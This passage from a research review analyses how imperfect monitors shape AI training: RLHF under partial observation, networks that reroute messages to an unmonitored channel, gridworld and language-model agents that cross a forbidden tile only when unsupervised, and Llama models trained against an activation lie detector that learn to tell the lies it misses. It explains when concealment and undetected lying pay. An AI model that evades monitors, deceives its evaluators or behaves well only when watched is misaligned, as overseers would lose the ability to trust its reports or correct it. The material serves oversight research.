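$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)).$$

A bar over either symbol means the average over a policy's runs. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, meaning that the evaluator overestimates it more and it looks better overall. It shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$, meaning that the evaluator underestimates it less but its true return is lower. In the CUDA example, suppressing errors at 50% suspicion raises $\bar{E}^+$ from 0 to 1.5. The 10% installation, attempted under 90% suspicion,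 lowers $\bar{E}^-$ from 5.4 to 0 and reduces true return by 3.5.

Their Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observation and the evaluator described above. Take a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and compare it with one that maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. The policy selected by training must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

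$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the right side is larger for it. The left side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with the lower $J$ is called overjustification.

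The theorem is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. It assumes the policy is already suboptimal, so it doesn't give the probability that a blind spot will cause a failure. The failure may also be pure overjustification, which can leave the evaluator better informed. Finally, the theorem describes the optimum with unlimited data, which a real training run may not reach if the agent never tries the concealed action.

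The definitions do not involve intention, and misleading the evaluator is not the same as performing badly. Lang and colleagues construct small examples in which the best policy looks better than it is, and others in which a poor policy looks worse than it is. The categories can also overlap. An agent that skips the NumPy installation under an optimistic evaluator counts as both deceptive and overjustifying, even though it does nothing to justify itself. It meets the definition of overjustifying because skipping the work eliminates the slight underestimation that a quiet success would have received.

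### When feedback still determines the true return

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learning system the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, fitted a reward function and computed the best policy under it. As they varied the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty, the CUDA agent switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy agent's behaviour differed from the prediction in four settings. The experiments used no human evaluators or language models, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how strong the effect is in practice.

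The learning system then received information about what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, so that it could infer the true return from the comparisons. Ordinary RLHF had chosen a suboptimal policy in four settings. With the added information, the system found the best policy in three of them but continued to suppress errors in the fourth.

That remaining failure has a mathematical explanation. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that turns a return function into the average the evaluator expects for each log. If a change $G'$ to the return function satisfies $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$, it leaves every expected return unchanged, so the evaluator would make exactly the same comparisons with or without it. The change must also be one that rewards for individual states can produce, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ denotes the set of return functions with that property. Feedback determines the true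 return, up to a constant, if and only if

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\},$$

where $\ker \mathbf{B}$ is the set of changes that $\mathbf{B}$ turns into zero. Lang and colleagues call this intersection the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons therefore determine only a weighted average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. A reward function can fit the comparisons while giving an arbitrarily high reward to success with errors suppressed, as long as the reward for the other kind is low enough to keep the average the same. An agent trained on such a function will suppress errors. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Other runs, whose logs show clearly what happened, determine the value of stopping, and the average for the silent log then determines the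 value of a quiet success.

A gap in the log does not always destroy the information that training needs, but even a very simple gap can. If an agent has three possible actions and two of them look identical, the feedback is compatible with a reward function that ranks one of those two highest, even if that action is the worst of the three. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which no rule for comparing observations would lead ordinary RLHF to the best action.

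When the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. The correction still requires a model of what the evaluator believes about every possible log. Lang and colleagues doubt that people form such detailed beliefs in complex environments and suggest modelling what people expect about a few relevant features instead.

### When the agent also describes what it did

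Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes agents that report on their own actions. They mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing, but they set this problem aside. A false denial is a report of this kind, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

Extending the model to include the agent's report in what the evaluator observes lets a denial affect the reward by changing $h$. In the CUDA example with $r = 1$, 90% suspicion removes the incentive to conceal, but a plain "No errors occurred" restores it if the sentence lowers suspicion to 80%. An evaluator who knew that honest and concealing agents write the same sentence would have no reason to become less suspicious. A checker that penalises only contradicted denials scores every silent log as if $h$ were zero.

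### Rewards that are missing

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a version of the monitored Markov decision process in which the environment produces a true reward at every step and a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent receives either the true reward or the symbol $\bot$, meaning the reward is missing. Its objective still includes every true reward, seen or unseen, as well as any penalty for being monitored. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

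In this framework a visible reward is always correct, whereas Lang's evaluator scores every run and is sometimes wrong. The agent therefore gains nothing from fooling the monitor, but it may lack the information it needs to learn. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button, which carries a penalty. Many exploration methods give untried actions a high estimated value and lower the estimate when the reward is smaller than expected. An agent using such a method would repeatedly take the small coin without pressing the button, because it would never see a reward that corrected its estimate.

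Parisi and colleagues solve this by sending the agent to whatever it has tried least. Their guarantee requires that every reward be visible under some circumstances. If one reward is never visible, the agent cannot distinguish tasks that differ only in that reward, just as an auditor cannot distinguish two sessions with identical logs. For such rewards, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the lowest possible value. In their example, an agent takes gold bars over an unseen outcome that may be a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. An agent that assumed the worst too early would avoid actions whose rewards are merely hard to observe, so their algorithm also makes it try repeatedly to observe each reward.

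### Three readings of an empty record

A trainer can treat an empty record as evidence that nothing happened, as a missing observation, or as a sign that the worst happened. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested different treatments of unseen rewards with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for overwatering. At each step, it could see its reward by taking a penalty of 0.2.

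When the researchers replaced unseen rewards with zero, the robot kept accepting a reward penalty to be monitored, because watering a dry plant appeared to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. When they discarded cases with unseen rewards, the robot accepted the penalty only when it watered. When they trained a second network to estimate the missing rewards, the robot learned to water properly and stopped accepting the penalty.

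The robot sought monitoring because unseen rewards counted as zero and the rewards it could observe were mostly positive. When the unseen reward is a penalty, as with false denials on an unrecorded route, counting it as zero makes the agent avoid monitoring instead.

Discarding the unseen cases can be worse. In the CUDA example, suppose the trainer drops every run whose log contains nothing about CUDA. This removes all the suppressed failures from the data, so the only remaining runs with error suppression are successes worth 11. Suppressing errors removes only failures, whereas the robot's choice to go unmonitored did not depend on how well it had watered. The next table compares the policies that would look best with $r = 1$.

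| Treatment of a log silent about CUDA | Installation succeeds 50% of the time | Installation succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full information, for comparison | Install, errors logged | Stop |
| Nothing happened | Install, errors suppressed | Install, errors suppressed |
| Unknown, run discarded | Install, errors suppressed | Install, errors suppressed |
| Assume a hidden failure | Install, errors logged | Install, errors logged |

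A trainer who treats the outcome as unknown can also estimate it, and what the agent learns then depends on how the estimate generalises. Mohammedalamen and Bowling monitored only the left half of the robot's room, and the robot learned to water plants properly in both halves. The network that chose its actions received information about whether the robot was being monitored, but the network that estimated rewards did not, so it gave the same action the same estimate in both halves. A language model trained directly on a checker's verdicts lacks this safeguard, because its reward differs between logged and unlogged actions.

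Estimation failed when the researchers put cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never observed it and watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. In a further test, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and optimised the robot's behaviour for the most pessimistic among random samples of them. This cut the watering of one unfamiliar plant to about a fifth, while the robot watered familiar plants slightly more than before. Pessimism limited to unfamiliar cases therefore harmed performance much less than assuming the worst about everything unmonitored.

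Assuming the worst about unobserved actions works best when an honest agent can choose to leave a record. A coding agent that can make the same change with a logged editing tool or an unlogged program would get more reward for using the tool, even if it took longer. But it would also avoid useful programs whose effects the log does not capture, such as ordinary installers. If nothing monitors the file system, assuming the worst penalises true and false denials of unlogged writes alike.

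## Experiments in which monitoring one route moves activity to another

The route inequality gives the conditions under which a less inspected route earns more reward, but a learner may never find that route, or may find a better alternative. Liu and Xia tested this with two small neural networks that had to develop a code together. Monitoring began only once the networks could communicate, so Liu and Xia could tell whether the networks stopped communicating or moved their messages elsewhere.

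### A sender, a receiver and two routes

Each round, the game independently draws a target and a key, each with four possible values. The sender sees both, picks one of eight messages and sends it by the public or the shadow route. The receiver sees the key, the route and, if it arrives, the message, then guesses the target. The public route carries no penalty and delivers 98% of messages. The shadow route carries a penalty of 0.08 per use and delivers only 84%, so the sender has little reason to use it without a monitor.

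The monitor can inspect a message and its route but never sees the key. The two networks share the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}[a = y] - 0.08\,\mathbb{1}[r = s] - \lambda I.$$

The first term is 1 if the guess $a$ matches the target $y$. The second subtracts the penalty for using the shadow route, and the third subtracts the penalty $\lambda$ if the round triggers it ($I = 1$). Nobody gives the networks a code or specifies which route they should use.

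Each run began with 2,000 updates without monitoring. Liu and Xia then made five copies of it and trained each for another 4,000 updates under a different condition. The copies had identical histories up to the split, so a later difference between them could not come from a lucky start. The first batch used 20 random seeds, and the second repeated the design with 20 new ones. At the split, 20 pairs in the first batch and 19 in the second had a working code.

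In two of the conditions, the public route was monitored far more than the shadow route. Under fixed partial monitoring, every inspected message incurred a penalty of 0.80. Under adaptive partial monitoring, the monitor was a third network, which learned to predict the target from the messages it inspected. It imposed the 0.80 penalty only when its prediction was correct and at least 45% confident, and it inspected each route more often as traffic there grew. Adaptive complete monitoring used the same network but covered both routes equally. The last condition had no monitor and a penalty of 1.10 for every correct guess. The sender and receiver never saw the coverage or the monitor's predictions, only the resulting rewards.

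| Condition after update 2,000 | Coverage, public / shadow | Final shadow share, batch 1 / batch 2 | Task accuracy, batch 1 / batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 0.138 / 0.138 | 0.988 / 0.974 |
| Fixed partial | 90% / 5% | 0.801 / 0.700 | 0.911 / 0.914 |
| Adaptive partial | Up to 95% / up to 15% | 0.838 / 0.713 | 0.905 / 0.913 |
| Adaptive complete | Up to 95% / up to 95% | 0.272 / 0.263 | 0.983 / 0.986 |
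| Charge on correct guesses | None | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.189 / 0.140 |

Compared with no monitoring, adaptive partial monitoring raised the shadow share by 0.701 in the first batch (95% interval 0.574 to 0.826) and by 0.575 in the second (0.412 to 0.737). Public messages fell from 86% of traffic to 16% in one batch and 29% in the other, so a supervisor who counted only those messages might have concluded that the networks had largely stopped communicating. But the receiver still guessed correctly about 91% of the time. When Liu and Xia froze the trained networks and shuffled messages between rounds with the same key, accuracy fell by 0.592 and 0.563, which shows that the receiver still relied on the content of the messages.

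The receiver sees which route the sender uses, so the choice of route can itself carry information about the target. In a third batch of 20 seeds, Liu and Xia erased the message and left only the route visible, and the receiver still guessed correctly 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They therefore describe the result as a reallocation of a joint code made up of message and route, rather than a simple move of unchanged messages to another route.

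### Why an accurate detector did not stop the messages

Under adaptive partial monitoring, the monitor eventually predicted the target correctly about 91% of the time. The networks moved their traffic to the shadow route because the monitor rarely inspected it, and the rewards show that this incentive was strong.

Without monitoring, a public message earns an average reward of about 0.985, including occasional lucky guesses when a message is lost. A shadow message earns about 0.80. At maximum partial coverage, the expected penalty is about 0.67 on the public route and 0.09 on the shadow route, which leaves roughly 0.31 for a public message and 0.71 for a shadow message. A perfect detector with the same coverage would strengthen the incentive to switch to the shadow route, because it would lower the public reward to about 0.24 and the shadow reward only to 0.70.

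A related game confirmed that a better detector can cause more displacement. The receiver privately held one of two questions about a digit that only the sender had seen, and each use of the shadow route carried a penalty of 0.5. A temporary teaching signal had helped the sender develop its code. When the monitor read only the messages, penalizing what it detected raised the shadow share by 0.74. When the monitor also knew the receiver's question, its accuracy rose by 28.5 percentage points, and penalizing what it detected raised the shadow share by 0.999. Communication did not become rarer, and the receiver's success stayed near 99% in both cases. The networks' reward was about 0.50 higher than if they had been confined to the public route, but about 0.50 lower than without monitoring.

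Complete coverage removed most of the migration in the main game, but communication continued because it still earned slightly more than the 0.25 a receiver would earn by guessing at random. A public message earned about 0.26 after charges at maximum coverage, compared with about 0.49 at the monitor's starting coverage of 65%. The shadow share stayed at about twice its unmonitored level. One likely reason is that the monitor could charge only for delivered messages, so the less reliable route incurred fewer charges.

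A larger penalty did end communication once both routes were covered. In the game with the private question, Liu and Xia varied the penalty and the cost of the shadow route separately. With the shadow cost at 0.5 and partial coverage, raising the penalty from zero to 8 increased the shadow share from 0.0002 to 0.99985, while the receiver's success stayed at about 99.5%. Under complete coverage, the same increase reduced success from 99.5% to 50.2%, which is about chance with two possible answers. Penalties of up to 2 had left communication intact under complete coverage. The experiment therefore supports both parts of the payoff calculation, that the blind spot has to be closed and that the penalty then has to be large enough.

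### Charging for correct guesses and for every message

The penalty on correct guesses applied whatever route the networks used to communicate, but it was larger than the reward, so it did not remove the benefit of communicating. A correct guess earned 1 and was penalized 1.10, so the pair lost 0.10 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The networks learned to answer wrongly, and their accuracy fell to 19% in the first batch and 14% in the second, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

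The receiver needs some information about the target to be wrong more often than chance. Shuffling the message and route together still changed 10% of its guesses in the first batch and 21% in the second, so some communication remained. Liu and Xia had planned to count this condition as a test of suppression, and it passed their numerical threshold. They withdrew it as evidence because guessing wrong on purpose was the best response to the reward.

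Their replacement added an option to stay silent and imposed a penalty of 1.10 for any message on either route, whatever the receiver guessed. A code had formed in 16 of 20 new runs before the penalty began. The networks ended up sending a message in 5% of rounds, compared with 73% in copies without the penalty, and 18 of the 20 pairs stopped sending messages. The other two still sent messages in about half of all rounds, although the penalty was larger than the reward for a correct guess. A payoff calculation shows which behavior training favors, but individual runs can settle on behavior with a lower payoff.

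This charge had no blind spot because the game recorded every transmission. It also applied to sending by any route, so choosing another route brought no benefit. A developer can penalise an agent's forbidden actions in this way only if the system records those actions on every route the agent could use.

### The tests that failed

Liu and Xia set thresholds for their tests in advance, and several tests failed. One of these checked whether the networks would learn to disguise their messages. The sender and receiver shared a key that the monitor couldn't see, and they could have used it to vary what each message meant. The monitor would then have had only a one in four chance of predicting the target, which was too little confidence to trigger a charge. The networks could have earned about 0.985 per round this way on the free public route, compared with 0.71 from a shadow message.

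The test required at least 10 of 20 pairs to keep their own accuracy at 80% or more, reduce the monitor's to 50% or less, and meet two measures of how far their code depended on the key. No pair met all of these criteria in either batch. In a separate task designed around secret communication, training on reward alone did not produce a confidential code in any of five runs.

So the networks missed the most rewarding way to avoid the penalty and took one that was easier to learn. The sender was already using the shadow route for about 14% of messages before monitoring began, and the receiver could read messages from either route. A code based on the key would have required the sender and receiver to change together. A language model can already word the same report in many ways, so this test is weak evidence that an agent would change its actions before its words.

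The silence experiment also failed its strictest test, for which Liu and Xia had required that shuffling messages change no more than 5% of the receiver's guesses on average. The two pairs that kept sending messages raised the average to 6%. Liu and Xia kept the threshold and reported the failure.

A third failure came in a simulation closer to a real network. It used delivery and delay measurements from 12 probes in RIPE Atlas, a public internet measurement project, but the labels and the monitor's errors were artificial. A learned policy could send each item through a public relay, send it through a shadow relay or defer it. With a high charge and partial coverage, almost all the monitored kind of traffic moved to the shadow relay, and the share delivered hardly changed. Under complete coverage, use of the shadow relay still rose slightly with the charge, by more than the test allowed.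 A charge on delivered items reduced delivery by almost 100 percentage points when the monitor's detection rate was 90%, but by only 20 points when it was 60%. Liu and Xia treat the simulation as a limit on their claims, not as evidence for a working defence.

The successful tests also have limits. The designers supplied the shadow route, so the networks did not have to discover it. The adaptive monitor learned from the true targets, which a checker that reads an agent's log does not have. The networks never describe what they did, so the game tests whether monitoring can change an agent's route but not whether it changes the agent's report. Liu and Xia claim only to have shown a possible mechanism, not that current language-model agents behave this way.

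### The absent supervisor

The networks in the communication game could respond to coverage only through its effect on their rewards. Other agents may be able to tell in advance whether a particular action will be checked. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small task for studying this. The agent moves across a grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 at the goal, and the shortest path crosses a marked tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of episodes, and only in those episodes does the agent lose 30 points for crossing the tile. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present.

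The designers want the agent to avoid the tile in both cases. They keep a hidden score that subtracts 30 for every crossing, whether or not the supervisor is present, and training uses only the visible reward. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the payoffs for his version of the task: 41 for the long path, and 47 for the shortcut before any penalty. The three obvious policies then have these average scores:

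| Policy | Visible reward, supervised | Visible reward, unsupervised | Average visible reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the long path | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the shortcut | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

An agent earns the highest visible reward by behaving well only under supervision. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The researchers considered this result expected, since the visible reward gave no incentive to do otherwise.

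In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the same task for language models by presenting the grid as text. The prompt identified the agent's symbol and the four possible moves but did not explain the goal, the tile or the supervisor. They first tested four models without further training. GPT-5-mini had an average visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking had 25.8 and 12.3.

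The visible and hidden scores differ only when a model crosses the tile unsupervised, and each such crossing adds 30 to the difference. The averages therefore imply one such crossing in roughly half of all episodes, or nearly every episode without a supervisor. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models preferred the shorter path whether or not the supervisor was present, so they were ignoring a signal that nobody had explained to them rather than exploiting a blind spot.

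#### What training changed

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four scored about −50 or worse, without the gap between visible and hidden scores that appeared later. In the two smallest models, training raised the visible reward sharply while the hidden score stayed near zero. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, but its training stopped before it fully converged because the budget was limited.

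The scores of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, suggest that it learned to respond to the supervisor and came closest of the models to behaving well only when watched. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages at most about 32 in visible reward, so this model, which averaged 40, must have avoided the tile in many supervised episodes. Its 15-point gap means that it still crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode. Both figures are close to those in the last row of the table. This is an inference from averages, because Çağatan and Zhao do not report the supervised and unsupervised episodes separately, and the training was incomplete.

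Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to a failure of exploration. In their account, the models were competent enough to find the shortcut at once, GRPO reinforced it, and the models never discovered the long path. The researchers tried a training method that gave credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of the model's recent moves, and a bonus for varied outputs. None of these removed the gap, and a larger bonus made the models incoherent.

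Poor exploration may explain why the smaller models crossed the tile even under supervision, but it can't explain the whole gap. Even a model that had tried every path would get more reward from the shortcut when the supervisor was absent (47 against 41). Better exploration could teach it to avoid the tile under supervision, but would give it no reason to avoid the tile when unsupervised. Given these rewards, it is unsurprising that the remedies failed.

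Another task in the same collection lets the agent change what the reward measures. The agent earns points for tomato plants that look watered, and stepping onto a bucket makes every plant look watered without watering any. GPT-5-mini had an average visible reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which is consistent with using the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had 5.0 on both. As in the supervisor task, the prompt did not state the objective. An explicit instruction like the one in the coding example might have changed the models' behavior. On a third task, a boat race, however, Çağatan and Zhao found that stating the goal helped one model substantially but did not eliminate the failure.

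#### A warning that also works without the supervisor

Gallego tested what happens when some information about unsupervised crossings does reach the agent. His agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their parameters stayed fixed, but after every three episodes each model reviewed the results and rewrote its own instructions. Besides the visible reward, the agent received a one-bit warning whenever a step was unsafe according to the hidden score, even if the supervisor was absent.

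After three rounds, Gemini had a median hidden score of 41, the score for always taking the long path, and Claude had a median of 25. Gallego writes in his discussion that both reached 41, but his results table does not support this for Claude. Without the warnings, Claude's median was 17, the score for always taking the shortcut. Gemini's was already 41 without them, so the warnings cannot fully explain its result. With three random seeds per model, these differences are only suggestive.

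In a separate test with Claude, Gallego added false warnings to safe steps. When at least 20% of safe steps triggered one, Claude's hidden score on the supervisor task fell from 41 to 17. At those rates, Claude's score did not fall as much in any of the other four gridworlds, probably because on the supervisor task the agent has to notice that the same step is unsafe in both kinds of episode. On the boat race, however, a false alarm rate of 5% did more damage than any higher rate. The warning system had access to the hidden score, so it never missed an unsafe step. A checker with a blind spot would miss the unsupervised crossings that Gallego's warnings revealed.

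### No direct test with false denials

None of these experiments combines a hidden action with a false statement about it. Searches of research preprints posted since mid-2025 found no experiment that penalises a tool-using language model for detected false denials while letting it use a tool the checker cannot see. The searches did not cover company blogs, forums or news, so an unpublished or informally reported test may exist.

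The nearest match is *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which uses GRPO to train agents on search, shopping and role-playing tasks while penalising deception. In one of its comparison methods, a fixed monitor reads the complete interaction, judges whether the agent was deceptive and sets the penalty according to the probability it assigns to that verdict. This method penalises language-model agents for deception, so it is much closer to the question than a game between two small networks. But because the monitor reads everything, the agent has no unrecorded tool to use, and the comparison cannot show whether it would move its actions out of view.

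A direct test would give an agent two tools that can make the same change and log the use of only one. The training reward would penalise denials that the log contradicts, while the experimenters kept a separate, complete record that never affected the reward. They could copy a partly trained model, as Liu and Xia copied their networks, and continue training the copies with no penalty, with a penalty based on the partial log, or with one based on a complete log. The separate record would show whether the penalty changed how often the agent broke its instructions, which tool it used or how it worded its denials. Another set of copies could be trained with no loss of reward for admitting a violation. If the payoff calculation is right, those copies should have little reason to hide violations, even with the unlogged tool available.

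## Language models trained against detectors that miss some cases

Liu and Xia's networks avoided a penalty by changing routes and never had to describe what they had done. An agent that reports on its own conduct can also avoid a penalty by wording a false answer so that the checker doesn't recognise it as false. The weakness is then the detection rate, because the checker inspects every answer but misjudges some. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning showed a plan to game its task, and the model kept gaming tasks but stopped showing the plan.

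### Questions about logged incidents

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. Each question comes with several background items, such as entries from a company's internal log, and an answer counts as deceptive only if the background directly contradicts it. Some of the deceptive answers are false denials. In one example, a language model plays an app whose log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. The model only reads about the incident and did not cause it, so the experiment tests how training changes denials but not the conduct behind them.

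The lie detector is a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Cundy and Gleave trained it on a correctly labeled 5% of the data and could then adjust how readily it flagged an answer as a lie. It caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers. Each flagged answer goes to an expensive reviewer, so a developer has a financial reason to accept a lower detection rate.

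A simulated rater then compared the two answers to each question, using the rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The rater preferred the truthful answer with probability

$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}},$$

where $R_t$ is the reward for the truth and $R_d$ the reward for the lie. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth in about 73% of comparisons. Cundy and Gleave put the figure for a detected lie at 5%, although their formula gives about 12% with these rewards.

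They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these choices in two ways. For GRPO, they fitted a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers the rater prefers, and used its scores to reinforce answers that the language model wrote itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. It makes the preferred answers in the dataset more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The model writes no answers of its own during this training, so the method is called off-policy. They used the detector only for labelling, and it read the original model's activations, so a trained model could evade it only by writing different answers.

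### Detection rate, exploration and the KL penalty

With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly with the detection rate. Models gave mostly honest answers when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, and they lied in over 85% of answers when it caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually as detection got worse and stayed below 25% at the detection rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. For comparison, the original model lied in 22% of its answers. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions, show the contrast:

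| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GPT-4o judged whether the answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but grading errors can't explain the gap between 8% and 93%.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. GRPO samples eight answers to each question and scores them all, so the model learns which of its own lies earn a high reward. DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it hard for the model to learn which lies escape detection. At a detection rate of 70%, a model that lied only as often as the raters preferred lies would lie in about 25% of its answers. The DPO models stayed much closer to this trend than the GRPO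 models did, and seem to have learned that raters often prefer lies without learning which ones the detector misses. Developers may be reluctant to give up exploration, however, because methods that train a model on its own answers tend to produce better models.

The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, mattered most when the detector was weak. At a detection rate of about 68%, GRPO models lied undetected in about 90% of answers when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. At about 91% detection, $\beta$ made much less difference. DPO models trained at this rate lied in fewer than 10% of answers at every $\beta$. Very low values of $\beta$ also made the GRPO models' answers repetitive and formulaic, which a developer might notice even if the detector did not flag them.

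Model size had no clear effect between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models of all three sizes that Cundy and Gleave tested became mostly honest at detection rates above 90%, and the results in the middle range varied too much to show a trend.

### Why models lied when the average lie lost reward

With these rewards, if the detector missed lies at random, lying would earn more than telling the truth only at detection rates below one third. At 70%, the average lie would earn $2 - 3 \times 0.7 = -0.1$ and the truth would earn 1. Most answers from GRPO models trained near that rate were lies, though the models should have become honest if the misses were random.

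Patterned misses can explain the difference. Suppose that the detector catches 90% of plainly worded lies, which make up three quarters of the data, and only 10% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is 70%, but a model that tells only the second kind of lie earns $2 - 3 \times 0.1 = 1.7$ for each one. If $t_k$ is the detection rate for lies of kind $k$, lying pays whenever

$$\min_k t_k < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

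over the kinds of lie that the model can produce. The average detection rate on a test set does not reveal this minimum.

The trained models' answers support this explanation. The detector used in training caught almost none of the lies that the GRPO models told. If it had missed 30% of lies at random, it would have caught about 70% of them however the models worded them. Many of the models' lies still had much higher detector scores than truthful answers, so a lower alarm threshold would have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms.

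Cundy and Gleave did not train a model against a detector with random misses, so it remains an inference that patterned misses explain the result. The reward model complicates this inference, because GRPO used its predictions rather than the rewards of 2, 1 and −1 directly. Noise in the raters' choices cannot explain the result by itself. With random misses at a detection rate of 70%, the formula above implies that raters would still prefer the truth in about 70% of pairs. A reward model that could tell only truth from lies would then favour the truth at any detection rate above about 38%, close to the original threshold of one third.

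Mistakes in the reward model may have mattered more. When the detector caught nearly all lies, the data contained few undetected ones, so the reward model could not learn to recognize them. Cundy and Gleave measured this with a second reward model trained on the exact rewards. At a detection rate of 88%, it identified about 35% of undetected lies, and the language model lied in about 25% of its answers. At 70%, it identified about 55%, and the language model lied in about 90% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement in the reward model can explain the whole increase in lying.

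By the formula for the best attainable model, a one-point reward advantage for undetected lies at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of lying by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the KL penalty would hardly hold a model back. The penalty did hold the model back, which suggests either that the reward model rated undetected lies only slightly above the truth or that training stopped well short of the optimum.

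The 0.7 figure for the switch to lying is also rough. In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave place the switch at about 60% with their standard reward model and about 75% with the one trained on exact rewards. Better knowledge of which lies would pass therefore led to lying at detection rates where the standard reward model still produced honesty, as expected if the misses follow a pattern. Cundy and Gleave could not set their standard detector to catch fewer than about 50 to 60% of lies, so the experiment does not test detection rates near one third.

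In the main experiment, the expensive reviewer cleared any truthful answer that the detector had wrongly flagged, so false alarms never lowered the reward for honesty. Cundy and Gleave also ran a preliminary version without the reviewer, in which every flagged answer scored −1. Its results were similar to the main experiment's at detection rates between 50% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where false alarms became common. They suggest that penalising truthful answers gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacts to. An automatic checker of an agent's denials, with no person reviewing its flags, would resemble the preliminary version more than the main one.

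### Errors that average out and errors that a model can learn

The difference between random and patterned misses has a simple mathematical basis, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, set out for models that solve mathematics problems. Let $R^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde{R}$ be the verdict of an automatic verifier. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho_1$, whatever the answer looks like, the average verdict is

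$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0.$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. Correct answers earn more on average as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. The errors shrink this gap and add noise, so the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing, but its updates still move it in the right direction on average.

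The same reasoning applies to a checker of denials. If its errors are random and it flags false denials more often than true ones, honest denials score higher on average. That advantage must still outweigh anything the agent gains from the action it is denying.

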